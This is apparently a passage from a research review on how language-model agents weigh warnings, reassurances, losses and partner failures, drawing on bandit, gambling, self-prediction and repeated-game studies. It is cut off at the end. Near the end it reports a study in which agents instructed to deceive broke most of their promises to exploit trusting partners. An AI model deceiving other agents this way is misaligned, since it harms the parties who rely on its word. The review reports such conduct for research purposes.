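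Finally, a comparison of reactions to warnings and reassurances has to present both in the same form. In *Hearsay or Fact?*, Jhang (2026) took 240 everyday situations and added a sentence that made some conclusion either more or less likely. The sentence appeared either as something the model had learned or as something that "someone said". Across 15 set-ups, including recent models such as GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, facts moved the estimates in the right direction by an average of 16 to 29 points. In 13 of the 15, hearsay moved them less, by 2 to 9 points. If an agent sees failures for itself but hears about successes from the partner, this difference alone will make it seem to overreact to danger.

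Jhang's experiment also shows that models asked for a single probability often choose one close to 0 or 100, which leaves little room to move further in that direction. Asking for five weighted estimates instead made extreme answers less common in every set-up, but in most set-ups it also made the estimates move less. Starting with evidence that supports an estimate of 25 or 75 percent avoids much of the problem without changing the answer format.

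The two effects would need different remedies. An agent with only a danger effect would drift towards suspicion whatever it believed at first, and giving reassurances more weight would correct this drift. The same change would make an agent with only a disagreement effect worse, because such an agent already gives up justified suspicions too easily.

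## Choice tasks and risk-taking

In most belief-revision experiments, the researcher decides what evidence the model sees. A working agent partly chooses its own evidence, because it learns how well a tool or partner performs by using it. Psychologists study this kind of learning with slot-machine tasks, in which a player repeatedly picks one of several machines and sees what it pays. Language models can do the same tasks in text, and their choices give some idea of how strongly they react to good and bad results.

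### Separate learning rates for good and bad surprises

In their 2024 study, Schubert and colleagues tested Claude 1.3, an Anthropic model from 2023. The model chose between two machines 24 times in each of four casinos. Each machine paid either 50 cents or nothing, and its chance of paying was either 25 or 75 percent. Before every choice, the prompt listed all of the model's earlier choices and winnings.

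The researchers analysed the choices with the Rescorla-Wagner model, a standard description of learning from rewards. The learner has an estimate $V$ of what a machine pays, and after receiving a payout $r$ it corrects that estimate:

$$V_{\text{new}} = V + \alpha\,(r - V).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the learning rate and $r - V$ is the surprise. If the estimate is 25 cents and the learning rate is 0.2, a win raises the estimate to 30 cents and a payout of zero lowers it to 20 cents. To test for asymmetric updating, researchers use one rate, $\alpha^+$, for results that are better than expected and another, $\alpha^-$, for results that are worse. A second equation gives the machine with the higher estimate a higher probability of being chosen. The researchers then look for the rates that best explain the player's choices.

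For Claude 1.3, the rates were 0.87 for good surprises and 0.10 for bad ones. A win would raise an estimate of 25 cents to about 47, while no payout would lower it only to 22.5. If a learner with these rates kept playing a machine that pays one time in four, its estimate would average 37 cents, although the machine pays an average of 12.5 cents a visit. It would value the better machine at 48 cents instead of 37.5, so it would still rank the two correctly but see a difference of 11 cents between them instead of 25.

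Two further experiments suggest that this apparent optimism is limited to the results of the model's own choices. In one, the model also saw what the machine it had not chosen would have paid, and it learned more from bad surprises about that machine than from good ones. In the other, some of the results came from visits on which "someone else" had played. The model gave good and bad surprises equal weight on those visits, while its learning rates for its own choices were 0.35 for good surprises and 0.08 for bad ones.

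Claude 1.3 gave extra weight to results that made its own choice look right, which were wins on the machine it chose and losses on the one it passed over. A generally optimistic learner would instead give extra weight to good news about either machine, whoever had played it. A model with two learning rates, one for results that supported the choice and one for results that counted against it, explained the data better than a model with four. If an agent treated partners this way, it would give too little weight to failures by a partner it had picked and too much to failures by one it had turned down. It would fairly judge a partner that somebody else had picked.

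A habit of repeating earlier choices could produce the same figures. A player that tends to stay with the same machine whatever happens will stay after losses, and this will look like a low learning rate if the analysis doesn't account for the habit. The habit would also make the player seem to ignore good news about the other machine, and it would have no effect when someone else plays. Schubert and colleagues accept that another process could cause the pattern.

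### Rigid choices and short memories

Later studies of newer models did not fit separate learning rates for good and bad surprises, so they neither confirm nor overturn the result from Claude 1.3. But some did find that models strongly tended to repeat their choices. In *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads*, Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026) gave DeepSeek, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 a bandit (slot-machine) task in which they chose between two planets that might hold gold. When both planets had gold 25 percent of the time, and with the least random output settings, the models switched planets after only 3 to 9 percent of failures. In at least 90 percent of games, they chose one planet at least 80 percent of the time.

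Repeating a choice did no harm in that version because neither planet was better. When one planet had gold 75 percent of the time, the three models at their best settings found gold on about 73 or 74 of 100 visits, close to the 75 expected from always choosing that planet. The experiment also involved no real danger, because the models lost nothing when they failed to find gold.

Models may react differently to losses than to gains. In *Semantic Bandits*, Austin, Suleman and Cheung (2026) compared a game in which three options paid averages of 75, 50 and 25 with one in which they paid -25, -50 and -75. Subtracting 100 from every payout doesn't change which option is best or by how much, yet models generally tried more options when the payouts were negative. In a second test, they chose the model's first option for it and varied the reward from -2 to 2. Qwen3-32B and OLMo-3.1-32B became much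 more likely to switch once the reward fell below zero, but the size of the reward had no consistent effect. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite showed this pattern in only one setting, clothing recommendations with descriptive labels.

Of these results, this one comes closest to showing a special reaction to bad news, but switching may be a sensible response. Austin and colleagues suggest that the models have learned from their training text to expect positive rewards. If so, a negative first reward is evidence that something better is available. Switching can also help a model avoid a bad option. When the payouts were positive and the researchers labeled the worst option "Highest", Qwen3-32B kept choosing it and incurred 71 to 90 percent of the greatest possible loss. The size of these effects is uncertain because each condition had only 10 or 20 runs.

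A strong reaction to bad news may also be brief. Horowitz and Plonsky (2025), in *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns*, had GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash choose between zero points and a gamble in each of 100 rounds. In one version, the gamble usually won 1 point but lost 10 points a tenth of the time. The other version reversed the wins and losses. The models received the results of both options every round, so they still got evidence about the gamble when they avoided it.

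Right after the gamble lost 10 points, the models rarely chose it. One round later this reaction had almost disappeared, and overall they took this losing gamble 74 to 90 percent of the time, compared with 71 percent for people. After the rare 10-point win, they chose the gamble much more often, but again only briefly. Because they reacted this way to both wins and losses, the pattern seems to reflect a short memory rather than a special sensitivity to losses. An agent like this would drop a partner immediately after a serious failure and return to it almost as quickly.

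The rigidity seen in the planet game doesn't carry over to every task. In *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026), reasoning models chose a series of laboratory experiments and revised their beliefs too much in response to new data, especially at first. Their stated beliefs correlated well with the experiments they chose. The analysis doesn't separate encouraging results from disappointing ones.

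Caution may even make a model slow to respond to a warning. *CheeseBench* (2026) converts rodent learning experiments into tasks for models. One is based on the shuttle box, in which an animal learns to cross to the other side when a signal warns of a shock. Most of the frontier models tested, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2, succeeded in only 10 to 40 percent of trials, although they did well on the benchmark as a whole. The smaller Qwen2.5-VL-32B reached 95 percent. Stronger models may hold back from acting early, while rewards are noisy, and so run out of time to learn, but the benchmark did not test that explanation.

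### Gambling tasks

When a task states the odds, the player has nothing to learn about them, and its choices reflect its attitude to losses instead. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Developmental trajectories of decision making and affective dynamics in large language models*, offered four OpenAI models a choice between a certain result and a gamble with two equally likely outcomes. Their analysis used a number $\lambda$ for how much a loss counts compared with a gain of the same size. In a simplified version, a gamble is worth

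$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{gain} - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lambda\,\text{loss}.$$

A player with a $\lambda$ of 2 should turn down an even chance of winning 15 points or losing 10, because the formula gives -2.5. With a $\lambda$ of 1 it gives +2.5, and the player should accept. GPT-3.5 weighted losses heavily, but the weight fell in later models and was at or below the neutral value of 1 in GPT-4.1. GPT-4.1 also gambled more than the earlier models, at about the same rate as the 747 people in the comparison group. Because $\lambda$ measures how much a loss matters to the choice, these results don't show whether the models overestimate the probability of a loss.

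Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior*, found that four of five models reacted more strongly to penalties than people did in the Iowa Gambling Task. In this task, players learn by experience that two decks of cards bring large rewards but even larger penalties. The four models were o4-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. GPT-4o reacted about as strongly as people did. All five models also scored better than people. A strong reaction to penalties isn't necessarily a mistake here, because it leads players away from the bad decks.

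The same models adjusted their bets little when the odds changed. Li, Zhang and colleagues showed them ten red and blue boxes, one of which hid a coin, and let them bet on the colour of that box. People bet more as the split went from 6:4 to 9:1. DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini bet around 90 percent at every split, while Gemini 1.5 Pro usually bet less than 30 percent. If a correct guess wins the stake and a wrong one loses it, betting the maximum on the more common colour gives the highest expected score at every split, so betting high every time may be sensible. Gemini's low bets seem to reflect a general caution that depends only weakly on the probability of losing.

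Losses can also lead to more risk-taking. In *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?*, Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025) gave six models 100 dollars to play a slot machine on which they lost an average of 10 percent of each bet. When every bet was 10 dollars, the models went bankrupt in 0 to 3.1 percent of games. When they could bet between 5 and 100 dollars, the rates ranged from 5 to 72 percent. In these games, the share of their money they bet rose by 58 percent after a loss and 28 percent after a win.

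These two figures don't show that the models reacted more to losses than to wins. Someone who has 100 dollars, loses a 37-dollar bet and then makes the same bet again has raised the share of their money at stake from 37 to 59 percent, a relative increase of 59 percent. After a win, the player has more money, so the share rises only if they bet more. Lee and colleagues recognise this problem and treat the figure after losses as a measure of exposure to risk.

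The better evidence comes from changing when a model could set its bet. Llama-3.1-8B went bankrupt in 5 percent of games when it had to choose one bet and keep it, but in 85 percent when it could choose again each round under the same limit. In another task, asking the models to set their own profit targets roughly doubled bankruptcies, from about 19 to 36 percent. A loss on this machine gives the player no new information if the odds are known, and otherwise suggests that the machine is a bad one. Neither is a reason to risk more, so an agent that keeps betting after losses gives too little weight to a sign of danger.

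### Predicting their own success

An agent also needs to judge whether it is likely to fail. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, offered models a series of nine programming contracts. The model earned one dollar for a correct solution and lost one dollar for an incorrect one. Before deciding whether to accept each contract, it stated its probability of success. The researchers chose the tasks so that each model could solve half of them. The results of accepted contracts stayed in the conversation.

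Every model remained overconfident, predicting success in more than half of the tasks even after repeated failures. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its predictions or decisions, and its average profit stayed near zero. The Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 learned more from experience and earned much more. Claude 3.5 Sonnet lowered its stated confidence only somewhat, but it went from accepting nearly all offers to accepting about half by the fifth contract.

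The models' risk aversion explains how a small correction could change so many decisions. Barkan and colleagues estimated the stated probability of success above which each model accepted a contract. By the threshold formula given earlier, a model that requires a 75 percent chance of success weighs a one-dollar loss three times as heavily as a one-dollar gain.

Suppose a model's predictions are spread evenly between 70 and 90 percent. With a 75 percent threshold, it accepts three contracts in four. If failures lower all its predictions by 10 points, they range from 60 to 80 percent, and it accepts only one in four. Someone who saw only its decisions would think it had become much more cautious, although it is still far too confident.

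However, the estimates of risk aversion depend on the probabilities the models state. A model that states a 75 percent chance of success but acts on an estimate of 55 percent would appear to require a high chance of success, when it may only be exaggerating its chances. The models' decisions closely followed their stated probabilities, but they would also do so if the models were exaggerating.

The study also can't show whether failures affected the models more than successes did. The instructions told the models to take particular care to remember contracts they had accepted and failed, and that such failures were a sign of overconfidence. They gave no equivalent advice about successes, so a larger response to failure could come from following the instructions. The models also answered without writing out their reasoning, because otherwise they could have solved the task before predicting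 whether they would succeed.

Barkan and colleagues then tested models, including some that did reason, on longer software repairs, asking after each step for a new prediction of whether they would succeed. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Their confidence rose quickly on tasks they later solved, but it also rose, more slowly, on tasks they later failed. Only GPT-4o became much less overconfident. Most of these models responded too little to signs of failure, or perhaps didn't notice them.

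Training can improve an agent's predictions of its own success. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) rewarded an agent for stating probabilities that matched whether it completed simulated household tasks. The average gap between its stated confidence and its success rate fell from 0.42 to below 0.12. The trained agent could tell from its first step which tasks it was likely to fail, but it was much less able to tell a successful attempt from a failing one at the same task. So the training seems to have improved the agent's starting estimate more than its response to how an attempt was going.

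### Stated concern and the risks models take

A model that expresses a lot of concern about risk doesn't always avoid it. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models*, used a questionnaire that asks how risky various activities seem and how likely the respondent is to do them. Models rated risks to health and morality far higher than people do, but their reported willingness to take risks was often not correspondingly lower. In the terms used earlier, they combined a high estimate of danger with a high decision threshold. Both sets of answers are self-reports, though, and the models never had to act.

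Some newer models also show different attitudes to risk in questionnaires and in actual gambles. *Human-Like Generalization of Risk Preferences in LLMs* (2026) compares answers to a risk questionnaire with choices between lotteries. Grok 4.20 was willing to take risks in both, while Gemini 2.5 Pro avoided them in both. Gemini's stated reason for its reluctance to go white-water rafting was that its "core programming is based on safety and risk avoidance". Claude Opus 5, like most Anthropic models, gave relatively risk-tolerant answers on the questionnaire but was cautious in the lotteries. This may be because the questionnaire measures openness to new experiences, while the lotteries measure caution with money.

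According to *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026), earlier research mostly failed to find a strong link between what models report about their risk-taking and what they do. The same is true of people, whose answers agree across questionnaires but correlate only weakly with their behaviour in risk tasks. *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026) argues that certain models do have stable attitudes. Both findings can be true if a model behaves consistently within one kind of task but differently in another. Either way, a questionnaire poorly predicts whether an agent will run a suspicious file.

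### How a small bias crosses a threshold

Even a modest bias in updating can change what an agent does, because small errors can add up and push its estimate past the threshold for acting. Suppose an agent starts with a 5 percent probability that a partner is dangerous and stops working with it if the probability rises above 10 percent. Evidence arrives in pairs of one warning, with a likelihood ratio of 3, and one reassurance, with a ratio of 1/3. The agent decides whether to continue after each pair. It weighs reassurances correctly but multiplies the effect of each warning on its log-odds by 1.5.

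A probability of 5 percent is odds of 1 to 19. A warning should multiply these odds by 3, but this agent multiplies them by $3^{1.5}$, or about 5.2. The reassurance then divides them by 3. Each pair therefore multiplies the odds by $3^{0.5}$, or about 1.73, when it should leave them unchanged. After two pairs the odds are

$$\frac{1}{19} \times 3^{0.5} \times 3^{0.5} = \frac{3}{19},$$

which is a probability of 13.6 percent. The agent stops, while a fair updater is back at 5 percent and continues.

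The reverse bias makes an agent reckless. Suppose the initial evidence supports a 20 percent probability of danger, so the agent should stop. An agent that gives warnings their correct weight but multiplies the effect of reassurances by 1.5 divides its odds of danger by 1.73 with each pair of one warning and one reassurance. After two pairs, it estimates the probability of danger at 7.7 percent and carries on with a partner it should avoid. The table shows both biased agents and the corresponding fair updaters, with all entries in percent.

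| Pairs of cues | Fair, from 5 | Warnings weighted 1.5 | Fair, from 20 | Reassurances weighted 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 | 20 | 20 |
| 1 | 5 | 8.4 | 20 | 12.6 |
| 2 | 5 | 13.6 | 20 | 7.7 |
| 10 | 5 | 92.7 | 20 | 0.1 |

The stakes in the earlier example, one hour saved against nine lost, gave a threshold of 10 percent. With those stakes, the reckless agent loses an average of one hour on each task it accepts at a true probability of 20 percent. The suspicious agent forgoes an average of half an hour on each task it turns down at 5 percent.

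If the agents decided after every message instead of every pair, the fair updater that starts at 5 percent would also stop after each warning, when its estimate rises to 13.6 percent, and resume after the next reassurance. Failing to resume is therefore a better sign of bias than stopping, as long as the agent still receives the reassurance.

This drift also requires an agent that remembers earlier results. The models that Horowitz and Plonsky tested reacted mainly to the latest result, so they would swing back and forth instead of slowly becoming more suspicious or more reckless. The drift is most harmful when the evidence is mixed. If a dangerous partner produces warnings three-quarters of the time and a safe one produces them a quarter of the time, the reckless agent's log-odds of danger still rise by an average of 0.41 per message with a dangerous partner, compared with 0.55 for a fair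 updater, so it would usually recognise the danger, but more slowly. Whether that is soon enough depends on how much harm the partner can do first.

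## Repeated games and teams of agents

Unlike a slot machine, a partner in a repeated game may respond in kind to how an agent treats it. Over many rounds, the agent can come to trust its partners, stop trusting them and perhaps forgive them, so repeated games are an obvious place to test whether language models lose trust faster than they gain it. But in most of these games, researchers record only what agents do, and an agent can check or betray a partner for reasons other than distrust.

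### Learning to stop checking

Chen uses a survival game to track trust from when it first appears. In the game, checking a teammate's part of the password costs a coin. The model under test controls three of the four agents. The fourth, called D, is scripted so that Chen can choose the games in which it is wrong. Each agent starts a game with four coins and keeps whatever it has left if it escapes alive. Each agent also carries a running summary of events from one game to the next.

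The agents never see D make a mistake, so they have to infer it from a disagreement over D's part of the password or from the death of a teammate who submitted a wrong password. The table gives the average number of checks per game, excluding games in which D was wrong.

| Model | No memory | D always right | D wrong in game 1 only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.86 | 1.33 | 2.11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.30 | 2.20 | 2.19 |
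| GPT-5.1 | 2.80 | 0.42 | 1.18 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.64 | 0.63 | 2.76 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 1.94 | 1.15 | 2.32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.16 | 5.69 | 5.17 |

When D was always right, the first four models checked about 60 to 85 percent less than their memoryless copies. GPT-5.4-mini checked 41 percent less, but Chen's main table and appendix conflict on whether that drop is statistically significant. Gemini 2.5 Flash checked almost as often as its memoryless copy.

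The samples are small. Chen ran five series of games with a reliable D, ten series for each pattern of failures, and at least 50 separate games for each memoryless copy.

### After a failure

A single failure in the first game had very different effects across models. Gemini 3.1 Pro checked as much as its memoryless copy over the next ten games, although D made no more mistakes. GPT-5.1 and Opus checked more than they did with a perfect partner but still nearly 60 percent less than their memoryless copies. Sonnet's average hardly changed. These comparisons probably understate the failure's effect, because the average for a perfect partner includes the first game, when the agents knew nothing about D, and the average after a failure does not.

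Chen had D answer correctly for three games and then fail in the fourth and fifth, to break trust that had already formed. Opus's average rose from 1.33 to 2.51 checks and Sonnet's from 2.20 to 2.87. Both averages stayed far below the memoryless level, although they include the three games that D answered correctly.

The models also differed in whom they checked. After one early failure, GPT-5.1 directed 48 percent of its checks at D, compared with 7 percent for its memoryless copy. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the share was 28 percent with memory and 3 percent without. Opus and Sonnet directed about a quarter of their checks at D with or without memory, and Chen concludes that they respond to a failure by checking the whole team again.

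That description fits Opus better than Sonnet. Opus made about 0.36 more checks of D per game than it did with a perfect partner, and about 0.42 more of everyone else. Sonnet didn't change how much it checked or whom, so its response to one early failure shows no sign of wider suspicion. Checking everyone can also be sensible in this game, because a teammate's death proves only that some part of the password was wrong, whereas a disagreement over D's answer points to D.

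Chen reports that trust recovers more slowly than it forms. Models check a partner with a clean record less within a few games. When a partner fails in the first game, they reduce their checking gradually, and by the eleventh game most models still checked that partner more than a perfect one. A Bayesian could behave the same way. If reliable teammates fail 2 percent of the time and unreliable ones 30 percent, as assumed earlier, it takes about eight successes to offset one failure, and these series had only ten games left after the first. The rules of Chen's game don't specify how often each kind of teammate fails, so slow recovery alone can't show that a model overreacts to failure.

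### Two failures in a row

Chen's most surprising finding is that two failures in a row made the models more suspicious than two separate ones. Sonnet aimed 57 percent of its checks at D when D failed in games 1 and 2, but 24 percent when D failed in games 1 and 5. For Opus, the shares were 53 and 37 percent. The total number of checks barely differed, so consecutive failures mainly changed whom the models checked.

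Chen argues that a learner who only counts evidence would not do this. There were as many failures when they were separate as when they came in a row, and the second separate failure was more recent, yet the separate failures caused less suspicion. Chen proposes that the agents remember a compressed story, and two failures in a row fit the story that D is unreliable.

But some of the difference comes from which games go into the averages. When D fails in games 1 and 2, all nine games that Chen counts come after both failures. When D fails in games 1 and 5, three of the nine come after only one failure. When D fails in games 4 and 5, three come before any failure. A Bayesian who assumes that D's reliability never changes would therefore have the highest average suspicion in the first case and the lowest in the last, whatever the exact failure rates. From game 6 onwards, their beliefs would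 be the same in all three cases.

A partner's reliability can also change, which makes the timing of failures informative. Suppose D fails 5 percent of the time during a good spell and 50 percent of the time during a bad one. After each game, a good spell has a 5 percent chance of turning bad and a bad spell has a 20 percent chance of ending. An agent that knows this, and starts with a 20 percent probability that D is in a bad spell, would put that probability at 71 percent before game 6 if D had failed only in games 4 and 5, and at 53 percent if D had failed only in games 1 and 5. Both cases have two failures, the latest in game 5, so the 18-point difference is entirely due to how close together the failures are. An agent that thought D could not change would put the probability at 78 percent in both cases.

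So reacting more to clustered failures can be correct. However, an agent that expects partners to change should also give less weight to old failures. If D had failed in games 1 and 2, this agent's suspicion would be only 20 percent at the start of game 6. The possibility of change therefore doesn't easily explain why an early pair of failures left so much suspicion.

The table compares the average suspicion of these two calculated agents, over the games that Chen counts, with the share of checks that Opus and Sonnet aimed at D. All entries are percentages, but a probability and a share of checks are different quantities, so only the order within each column is comparable.

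| Games in which D failed | Agent that assumes D can't change | Agent that assumes D can change | Opus 4.6 | Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 60 | 25 | 53 | 57 |
| 1 and 5 | 48 | 29 | 37 | 24 |
| 4 and 5 | 34 | 26 | 27 | 39 |

Opus's results are in the same order as the simplest Bayesian's, so they aren't evidence of a departure from Bayesian updating. Sonnet's are harder to explain that way, because it checked D more after the paired failures in games 4 and 5 than after the separate ones, as we would expect from a clustering effect. But each figure comes from only ten series of games, and Chen gives no margin of error for these comparisons. A better test would compare games 6 to 11 after failures in games 4 and 5 with the same games after failures in games 1 and 5.

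An agent might also reasonably remember two early failures for longer than a single breakdown would justify, because their timing is evidence about the partner that stays relevant after the breakdown ends. Two failures in a row suggest a partner that breaks down for a while, whereas two separate failures suggest one that makes occasional slips.

A good first impression protected D with only some models. In games 9 to 11, Opus aimed 39 percent of its checks at D if the failures had come in games 4 and 5, and 55 percent if they had come at the start. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro instead checked D more after the later failures, at 92 percent versus 82 for GPT-5.1 and 43 percent versus 21 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The simplest explanation for these two models is that the later failures were still recent.

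### The cost of never trusting

Gemini 2.5 Flash, which never formed trust, earned the least under every pattern of failures. It averaged 0.69 to 1.17 coins per agent per game, while GPT-5.1 averaged 2.60 to 3.80. In the series where D sometimes failed, 44 percent of Flash's agents survived, compared with 84 percent of GPT-5.1's. Of the Flash agents that died, 99 percent died because nobody had submitted a password and 1 percent because the password was wrong.

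Indecision was the main cause of death for every model, though, and accounted for 68 percent of deaths even with GPT-5.1. Flash may both hesitate and check because of a general caution that has little to do with its teammates. To test whether excessive checking causes indecision, Chen would have to limit the checking and see whether Flash then submitted more passwords. The result also depends on a rule that punishes delay, since an agent that can wait without penalty loses only what the checks use up.

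Models that formed trust readily didn't always do well either. Gemini 3.1 Pro earned 3.79 coins with a perfect partner, almost as much as GPT-5.1, but only 1.92 when D failed in the first two games. Sonnet's earnings fell less, from 3.08 to 2.71. A team that expects failures might do better with Sonnet, even though Sonnet earns less when nothing fails.

### Longer memories and less cooperation

Chen's agents remembered a summary, but Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Memory Curse*, gave agents exact records of past rounds and varied how many they could see, from none to 80. Seven open models played four games against copies of themselves for up to 500 rounds. In each game, a player can gain in the short run by acting selfishly, but everyone does better if all cooperate. The researchers instructed the models to maximise their long-run total payoff and told them that another round would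 follow with 99 percent probability.

Most models seldom cooperated when they saw no history. They usually cooperated most when they could see one to five past rounds. As the visible history grew further, cooperation fell in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game and stayed at 95 percent or above in the other ten. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if they both cooperate than if they both defect. GPT-OSS-20B cooperated in this game 92 percent of the time when it saw two rounds and 21 percent when it saw 80.

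The effect varies a lot in size across the 18 cases. For Mistral-7B in the trust game, for example, cooperation fell only from 38 to 35 percent. Each result is an average of three runs, and some of the runs differed widely.

To separate the effect of the record's length from that of its content, Liu and colleagues kept the record at 80 rounds but replaced 78 of them with invented rounds in which both players cooperated. They used the trust game, another game in which each player chooses to cooperate or defect. The table gives the percentage of cooperative moves.

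| Model | 80 real rounds | 2 real rounds | 78 invented cooperative rounds and 2 real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 9.5 | 51.2 | 84.0 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 3.4 | 28.7 | 36.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 6.9 | 50.8 | 97.4 |
| Llama-4-Scout-17B | 2.2 | 45.0 | 87.9 |
| Mistral-7B | 34.8 | 37.8 | 45.4 |

The invented rounds restored much of the lost cooperation, so the length of the record was not the main problem. In all five models, they also raised cooperation above the level with only two real rounds. Long records therefore shifted cooperation in both directions. For Llama-3.3-70B, the long bad record lowered cooperation by 44 points and the long good one raised it by 47. The bad record had the larger effect for Gemma, and the good one did for Mistral. The two records weren't equally strong evidence, because the invented rounds were all cooperative while the real ones were mixed. Still, these results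 show no consistent sign that models give past betrayals extra weight.

Cooperation could collapse without any such bias. If each player tends to continue whatever pattern dominates the record, a few early defections will produce more, which stay visible for the next 80 rounds. Neither player has to misjudge the other for this to happen, and the same tendency preserves cooperation when nobody defects early. A player can also defect without distrusting its partner, since defecting in the prisoner's dilemma scores higher in the current round even if the partner is certain to cooperate.

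When Liu and colleagues paired a player who saw 80 rounds of history with one who saw two, the player with the longer memory cooperated 10 to 28 percentage points less in the trust game, although both had played the same rounds. The pattern did not hold everywhere. In a three-player game about contributing to a shared pool, Llama-4-Scout groups with two long-memory players and one short-memory player cooperated 90 percent of the time, compared with 83 percent for groups with only short-memory players and 46 percent for groups with only long-memory players.

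### Suspicion or lost foresight?

Liu and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to a loss of forward-looking reasoning, and less to growing paranoia. They counted words in the reasoning that models wrote before each move. Among the five models with published totals, the frequency of words such as "betray", "risk" and "defect" changed little between the 2-round and 80-round conditions, with changes ranging from an 11 percent fall to a 7 percent rise. Words such as "trust", "mutual" and "fair" became rarer in all five, by 7 percent in Llama-4-Scout and 57 percent in GPT-OSS-20B.

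These counts weigh against the idea that models with long memories fill their reasoning with talk of betrayal, but they are weak evidence about why the models stopped cooperating. An agent that has settled into defecting has less reason to mention mutual benefit, so the missing words could result from the collapse in cooperation. The counts also treat "trust" as a cooperative word even in a sentence like "I cannot trust this player". Most importantly for the question of unequal updating, a model could mention betrayal as often as before but give each mention more weight.

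A second measure, from Liu and colleagues, divides the number of forward-looking terms by the combined number of those terms and words from a list that includes "risk", "betray" and "suspicious". At 80 rounds, the ratio averaged 0.504 in the ten combinations that kept cooperating and 0.340 in the other 18. The lower ratio could reflect more suspicion, less forward-looking reasoning, or both, and the measure can't distinguish between them.

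They also trained Mistral-7B on examples of forward-looking reasoning from the shared-pool game. With 80 rounds visible, its cooperation in the trust game rose from 35 to 100 percent, and it improved in the other three games too. The researchers selected the examples for their reasoning and ignored the final choice. But 98 percent of the forward-looking examples ended in cooperation, so the model may simply have learned to cooperate.

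Asking models to answer without written reasoning had mixed effects. Llama-3.3-70B's cooperation in the trust game rose from 7 to 100 percent with 80 rounds visible, while Gemma's fell from 9.5 to 0.1 percent. A model that reasons in writing can list past offences, as Liu and colleagues suggest, but it can also find a reason to make a fresh start.

### Getting back to cooperation

Two agents that are both defecting each need a reason to believe the other will stop. Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026), in *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games*, tested whether messages can give them one. Copies of Gemma-3-12B played 30 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. The experimenters reversed each move with a probability of 10 percent, so a player who saw a defection couldn't be sure the other had intended it.

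After both agents had defected, agents with neutral instructions returned to cooperation with probability 0.09 without messages and 0.22 with them. If these probabilities stayed constant across rounds, an agent would take about 11 rounds on average to try cooperating again without messages and between four and five with them. Neutral agents broke about 1 percent of the promises to cooperate that they made in their messages, so believing a promise was usually right.

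These two numbers cover only the return to cooperation. To tell whether trust falls faster than it rises, one would also need to know how readily the agents stop cooperating after a single defection. The random reversals could make that comparison fair. If one scripted partner always tries to cooperate and another always tries to defect, the second is nine times as likely as the first to end up defecting, and the first is nine times as likely as the second to end up cooperating. A defection and a cooperative move are then equally strong evidence of which partner the agent faces, which is rare in a trust game.

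An agent that believes messages is also easier to exploit. Tirapongprasert and colleagues instructed some agents to deceive, and these agents broke 84 percent of their promises. The researchers then placed one deceptive agent among three neutral ones in a game in which some players must clean a shared orchard so that others can harvest apples. Without messages, the deceiver earned 3.92 per round and each neutral agent earned 2.03. With messages, the deceiver earned 7.87 and each neutral agent earned 1.21. The neutral agents trusted reassurance too much, or at least failed to act on their distrust.

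#### Apologies and compensation

In *From Apology to Action*, Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues (2026) tested four newer models with a shorter procedure. They told two copies of a model how a round of the prisoner's dilemma had ended. Each copy decided whether to apologise, saw the other's decision and message, and then made one more move. In a second experiment, a copy that apologised could also take over some of the other's penalty points.

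The table covers cases in which one agent defected while the other cooperated. The first two columns give the percentage of agents that cooperated next after the offender apologised in the first experiment, where apologies were free. The last two columns come from the second experiment.

| Model | Offender cooperates | Victim cooperates | Offenders who paid compensation | Both cooperate after payment |
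|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 73 | 76 | 14 of 30 | 3 of 14 |
| GPT-5.5 | 96 | 66 | 29 of 30 | 29 of 29 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99 | 46 | 8 of 30 | 8 of 8 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 48 | 21 | 30 of 30 | 1 of 30 |

Victims often forgave, but they did not always do so when forgiveness was warranted. When Gemini was the victim, it cooperated less than half the time, although as the offender it almost always cooperated after apologising. When both agents had defected, GPT-5.5 and Gemini returned to cooperation almost every time. A past defection was therefore not enough to stop these two models cooperating, and their response also depended on who had suffered from it.

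Compensation had no consistent relationship with forgiveness. With Claude, both agents cooperated after 21 percent of paid apologies and 56 percent of unpaid ones. All 30 of Mistral's offenders paid, and 18 of them then cooperated, but only one victim did. Average payments ranged from 3.5 to 5 points, which covered at most half the harm from the 10-point penalty.

The agents chose for themselves whether to apologise and pay, so these results don't show what effect an apology has. With Claude, offenders that apologised cooperated 73 percent of the time, compared with 41 percent for those that didn't. The apology could explain the difference, but so could a prior inclination to cooperate among the offenders that apologised. GPT-5.5 and Gemini apologised after nearly every defection, so there are almost no cases without an apology to compare with. An experimenter could separate the two explanations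 by attaching apologies to some defections at random.

Some agents also seem to have misread the game. In one exchange, Claude proposed that both players "cooperate" by choosing the option that meant defection. Someone who saw only the moves would mistake this for a refusal to forgive. Ufeoshi and colleagues don't say how common such mistakes were, since they chose the exchanges as illustrations.

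#### When partners start keeping their promises

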